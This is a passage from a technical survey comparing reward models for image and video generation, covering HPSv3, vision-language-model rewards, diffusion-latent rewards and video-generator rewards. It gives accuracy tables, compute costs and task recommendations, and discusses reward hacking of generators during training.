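HPSv3 also treats each score as uncertain. For every image, the head outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, which define a normal distribution over possible scores $r$. The probability that image 1 beats image 2 is the Bradley–Terry formula averaged over both distributions:

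$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \iint \sigma(r_1 - r_2)\,\mathcal{N}(r_1;\, \mu_1, s_1)\,\mathcal{N}(r_2;\, \mu_2, s_2)\,dr_1\,dr_2$$

Suppose the first image's mean score is 2 higher than the second's. The first image wins with a probability of 0.88 if the scores have no spread, and about 0.73 if each has a spread of 2. If the annotator chose the second image, the spread lowers the loss from about 2.1 to 1.3, so a careless label has less effect on training. In practice, modelling the spread raised accuracy on HPDv3 only slightly, from 76.3% with the ordinary pairwise loss to 76.9%.

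The next table gives the preference accuracies that Ma and colleagues report on four test sets.

| Reward model | Starting model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | CLIP-H | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| MPS | CLIP | 67.5% | 63.1% | 83.5% | 64.3% |
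| HPSv3's data, CLIP | CLIP-H | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| HPSv3's data, small VLM | Qwen2-VL-2B | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Model size seems to matter more than switching from an encoder to a VLM. The 2-billion-parameter version of the VLM beat CLIP-H by 3 points on HPDv3 but scored lower on the other three test sets. Only the 7-billion-parameter version clearly outperformed CLIP-H.

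HPSv3 leads by 11 points on HPDv3 partly because its training data came from the same collection. Its figure for Pick-a-Pic is also doubtful. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the released model under Pick-a-Pic's official scoring rules and reports 65.1%, which would put it 5 points behind PickScore. On GenAI-Bench, a test from an open platform for comparing generators, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports 71.0% for HPSv3 and 70.0% for PickScore. The gap on Multimodal RewardBench 2 was similarly small. A developer whose images differ from those in HPDv3 should therefore expect a modest improvement over PickScore.

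There is some evidence that HPSv3 is better for selecting images. Ma and colleagues used several reward models to choose among four generators for each prompt, then to refine the chosen image over several rounds. In a study of 100 prompt-image pairs, people preferred the HPSv3 result to the ImageReward result 87% of the time. PickScore's selections tended to be oversaturated.

### Adapters and yes-or-no answers

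A single VLM can also serve as several reward models. LLaVA-Reward starts from Phi-3.5-vision, which has 4.2 billion parameters, and adds a small set of trained weights (a LoRA adapter) for each criterion. The developer swaps adapters to switch from scoring prompt match to scoring image quality or safety.

In a decoder, a prompt that comes after the image can't affect the image's vectors, and BiArbiter addresses the same weakness for text. Information from the image also fades in the later layers. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a reward head that lets the final text vector draw directly on the early image vectors through cross-attention. On MJ-Bench, this raised accuracy on safety from 81.1% to 92.1% and on image quality from 87.7% to 91.2%, but lowered it on prompt match from 68.6% to 66.2%.

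Whether LLaVA-Reward outperforms the encoders depends on the criterion. With ties excluded, HPS v2.1 is still ahead of this version of LLaVA-Reward on prompt match (70.1%) and image quality (93.5%), though LLaVA-Reward gives far fewer tied scores. LLaVA-Reward is far ahead on safety, but its adapter was trained on about 8,100 images labelled safe or unsafe, and the encoders had no such training. Some of that gap may come from the labels, and an encoder with a small safety head might narrow it.

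Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, replace the reward head with a question. The VLM receives the prompt $c$, a reference image $x_1$, a new image $x_2$ and an instruction $i$ that lists the criteria. The reward is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better:

$$R = P(\text{"yes"} \mid x_1, x_2, c, i)$$

This format uses the VLM's existing ability to predict the next token, as TinyRM's fill-in-the-blank format does for text. The team also trained the model to explain its verdicts, using explanations from a larger VLM as training data. During generator training, the answer comes before the explanation, so the reward needs only one token and has a usable gradient. The reference image is the best of several that the generator made earlier for the same prompt.

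Wu and colleagues built versions of their reward model with 1 to 26 billion parameters and report that larger ones led to better images and less reward hacking. Part of their evidence is that rewards still varied late in training, while a 2-billion-parameter model with an ordinary reward head gave nearly uniform rewards. Uniform rewards can mean that the generator has collapsed onto one kind of image. Varied rewards are weaker evidence that reward hacking is absent, because a generator can exploit a flaw in the reward model on only some prompts.

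### How a generator's network scores an image

A diffusion model has to represent composition, texture and object shape to produce them. Several papers from 2026 use these representations to build reward models. These models take as input the latent, the compressed version of the image on which the generator works, so the decoder doesn't have to run. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 512 by 512 image has 786,432 pixel values but only 65,536 latent values.

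Yang and colleagues' DiT-Reward works as follows:

1. Take the finished latent $z_0$ and mix in a little noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\epsilon, \qquad \tau = 0.005$$

2. Run the noisy latent and the prompt through the network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.
3. Collect the image vectors from four of its 38 layers and average each layer's vectors over all positions.
4. Join the four averages into one vector of 9,728 numbers, which a reward head turns into a score.

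The noise is added because the network was trained on noisy latents, and a perfectly clean one would be unlike its training inputs. Training uses the usual pairwise loss.

DiNa-LRM, the reward model from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, uses much more noise. It scores images at a noise level of $t = 0.4$ and trains on levels from 0 to 1. Since noise hides differences between images, the training loss assumes that preferences become less certain as $t$ rises:

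$$P(x^+ \succ x^-) = \Phi\left(\frac{r^+ - r^-}{\sqrt{2(2t^2 + 0.01)}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. A score gap of 0.5 gives a probability near 1 at $t = 0$, 0.73 at $t = 0.4$ and 0.62 at $t = 0.8$. A version trained only on clean latents predicted 59.2% of choices on HPD v2. Training at random noise levels raised this to 78.7%, and the adjusted uncertainty raised it further to 82.1%.

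Random noise also makes the score slightly random. When the team scored 1,000 pairs ten times each at $t = 0.4$, an average of 2.3% of verdicts disagreed with the majority verdict for their pair. This is small, but developers comparing very similar images may want to reuse the same noise for all of them.

DRM uses such a network's ability to judge unfinished images. Its accuracy on the HPDv3 test set was 74.0% on clean latents, 73.0% halfway through the noise schedule and 65.1% three quarters of the way to pure noise. In GRPO, the developer can therefore branch into six candidates at each step, score them and reward that step alone, instead of giving every step the same credit. The paper reports that this reached the same reward about 3.5 times faster, measured in GPU-hours. It also slightly raised scores on ImageReward (from 1.14 to 1.17), PickScore and HPSv3.

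### Accuracy and cost on images

The table compares these models with HPSv3. All of them learned from HPDv3, and all but DiNa-LRM also trained on other preference data.

| Reward model | Size of the network | ImageReward | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 7 billion | 66.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| DiNa-LRM | 2 billion | 60.3% | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| DRM | 2 billion | 64.1% | 82.2% | 74.0% |
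| DiT-Reward, frozen network | 8 billion | 57.5% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
| DiT-Reward | 8 billion | 67.0% | 85.6% | 77.6% |

At about 2 billion parameters, the generator-based models clearly beat the small version of HPSv3, which scored 66.3% on HPDv3. At full size, DiT-Reward and HPSv3 are nearly level. The frozen version, which trains a small head on an unchanged generator, beats every CLIP-based reward on HPDv3 by at least 6 points, but on the ImageReward test set it does no better than CLIP-H without fine-tuning (57.1%).

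DiNa-LRM shows the same pattern. It beats PickScore by 9 points on HPDv3 but scores lower on the ImageReward test set and on GenAI-Bench (68.4% against 70.0%). Generator-based rewards may need more varied preference data before they can safely replace CLIP in general use.

Pretraining helped DRM, which reached 71.9% on HPDv3 from pretrained weights and 59.3% from random ones after one pass through the data at the same resolution. This supports using a pretrained generator, but it doesn't show that a model learns more about image quality by generating images than by matching them to captions. Testing that would require a comparison with a CLIP-style encoder of the same size, trained on the same preferences with settings chosen for that encoder.

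Skipping the decoder saves time and memory. Yang and colleagues measured the cost of scoring one 512 by 512 image on the same graphics card:

| Reward model | Input | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Pixels | 89 ms | 16.0 GB |
| DiT-Reward | Pixels | 154 ms | 27.2 GB |
| DiT-Reward | Latent | 54 ms | 16.1 GB |

DiT-Reward is faster than HPSv3 only if the generator uses the same kind of latent. For images from any other source, it is slower and needs far more memory. Scoring latents directly saves more when training uses reward gradients, because the gradients don't have to pass back through the decoder. In one ReFL step at 1024 by 1024, DiNa-LRM used 51% less peak memory and 71% less computation for the reward than HPSv3.

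Yang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on each reward with Flow-GRPO and had GPT-5 rate the images. Over 18 checkpoints, the average rating was 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3. The generator scored 7.29 before training, so training with HPSv3 slightly lowered the average rating. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated both trained versions above the original and rated the DiT-Reward version highest. HPSv3 kept a small advantage in prompt match.

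Both runs ended in reward hacking at around step 1,020. HPSv3 pushed images toward high saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward produced muted colours and unrequested faces. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* also found unwanted objects and drifting style after long training on DiNa-LRM, and warns that a reward based on latents can miss faults that appear only in the pixels. A reward model that starts from the same network as the generator may also share some of its weaknesses.

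### Video generators as reward models

Skipping decoding matters more for video because a clip has many frames. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) took the first eight blocks of Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator, and added a head that predicts whether the motion is acceptable. They fine-tuned both on about 24,000 generated clips, mostly of people, labelled by professional annotators. The model reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for VideoReward, which is built from a VLM.

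In tests, training with a pixel-based reward ran out of memory on all 81 frames and took 72 seconds per step on only the first frame. Training with the latent reward used all 81 frames, took 51 seconds per step and needed 67 GB of memory.

A latent reward can also act early in sampling, when the generator determines the main movements. Mi and colleagues raised VBench's movement score from 22 to 44 by applying the reward only in the last third of sampling, and to 68 by applying it throughout. More movement isn't always better, but the score for correct human anatomy also rose, from 84.2 to 94.7.

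Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GenRM-Flow*, do without a reward head. They train a copy of the video generator on human choices with DPO, then compare its predictions with those of the original. For a clip $x_0$ mixed with noise $\epsilon$, both networks predict the direction $v = \epsilon - x_0$. The reward is the difference between their errors, averaged over noise levels:

$$R(x_0, c) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|v_{\text{ref}} - v\|^2 - \|v_\theta - v\|^2\right]$$

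Suppose the original network has an error of 0.50 on each of two clips, and the trained copy has 0.48 on the first and 0.51 on the second. The first clip gets a positive reward and the second a negative one. This works because DPO makes good outputs more probable relative to the original model, and a lower prediction error serves as a proxy for a higher probability.

Fu and colleagues trained all the models they compared on the same 79,797 pairs, which people had judged for motion quality. On 4,800 held-out pairs, GenRM-Flow predicted 89.0% of the choices, the design by Mi and colleagues 82.6%, and a VLM reward built from Qwen3-VL-8B 78.3%. Even a version of GenRM-Flow with 1.3 billion parameters reached 86.8%. This is good evidence that a video generator can judge motion better than a mid-sized VLM, but not that it can judge prompt match better, since the annotators weren't asked about that.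 GenRM-Flow also has to run two copies of the generator, and Fu and colleagues don't report how long scoring takes.

### Where encoders keep an advantage

Encoders are much smaller than vision-language models. ImageReward has 478 million parameters and PickScore 986 million, so PickScore's weights fit in about 2 GB at 16-bit precision. HPSv3, which uses a vision-language model, needs 16 GB of memory to score a single image. A developer with one ordinary graphics card can therefore keep an encoder reward in memory beside the generator.

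The reward model's speed matters little when the generator is slow. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took 2.88 seconds to make an image in the DRM experiments, so even HPSv3's 89 milliseconds would add only about 3%. Speed matters much more for sorting existing images. At the 4,000 pairs a minute that Hessel and colleagues reported for a small version of CLIP, scoring ten million images would take less than two days on one consumer GPU. HPSv3, at 89 milliseconds per image, would take about ten days on a much newer GPU, though batching would shorten that.

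VLMs that write an explanation before the verdict are slower still. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per image for LLaVA-Reward and 7 seconds for EvalAlign, which writes its assessment as text.

Vision-language models can also supply reward gradients, but computing an encoder's gradient takes less memory, which may determine whether ReFL or VADER fits on the available hardware.

A specialized encoder can also be more accurate than a VLM. V-JEPA 2 was better than Qwen3-VL at selecting physically plausible videos, TinyRM's reasoning specialist matched a language model 175 times its size, and a fine-tuned BERT-style encoder was better than a 14-billion-parameter language model at checking short answers. In each case, the task was narrow and close to what the encoder was pretrained or fine-tuned on. VLMs are stronger when the task is broad or the prompt is complicated. On Multimodal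 RewardBench 2, the best prompted VLMs now score nearly 20 points higher than HPSv3.

A developer can also train with an encoder reward and use a large VLM for occasional checks, so that the VLM runs on hundreds of images instead of hundreds of thousands.

The table gives suggested starting points for common tasks. Its fourth column lists the human judgments a developer would need beyond what released models already include.

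| Task | Computing budget | Reward gradients | Preference data needed | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a target image in code | Small | Not usable | None | Frozen DINO, with depth |
| Sorting many images by appeal | Small | Not needed | None | PickScore or HPS v2 |
| Training an image generator on general preference | Medium | Yes | None | HPSv3, or HPS v2 if memory is short |
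| The same, at high resolution | Large | Yes, without decoding | About a million pairs, available in public datasets | Reward model from the same family as the generator |
| Counts, positions and long prompts | Large | Usually not | None | A strong prompted VLM, plus an object detector |
| Image safety | Medium | Yes | Several thousand labelled images | VLM with an adapter |
| Physical plausibility of video | Medium | Yes, but of little benefit | None | V-JEPA 2 with best-of-N |
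| Motion quality of video | Large | Yes | Tens of thousands of labelled clips or pairs | The video generator's own network |
| Text answers with a known solution | Small | Not usable | Labelled answers | Fine-tuned BERT-style encoder |
| Open-ended text | Medium to large | Not usable | Pairs of answers | Reward model built from a decoder |
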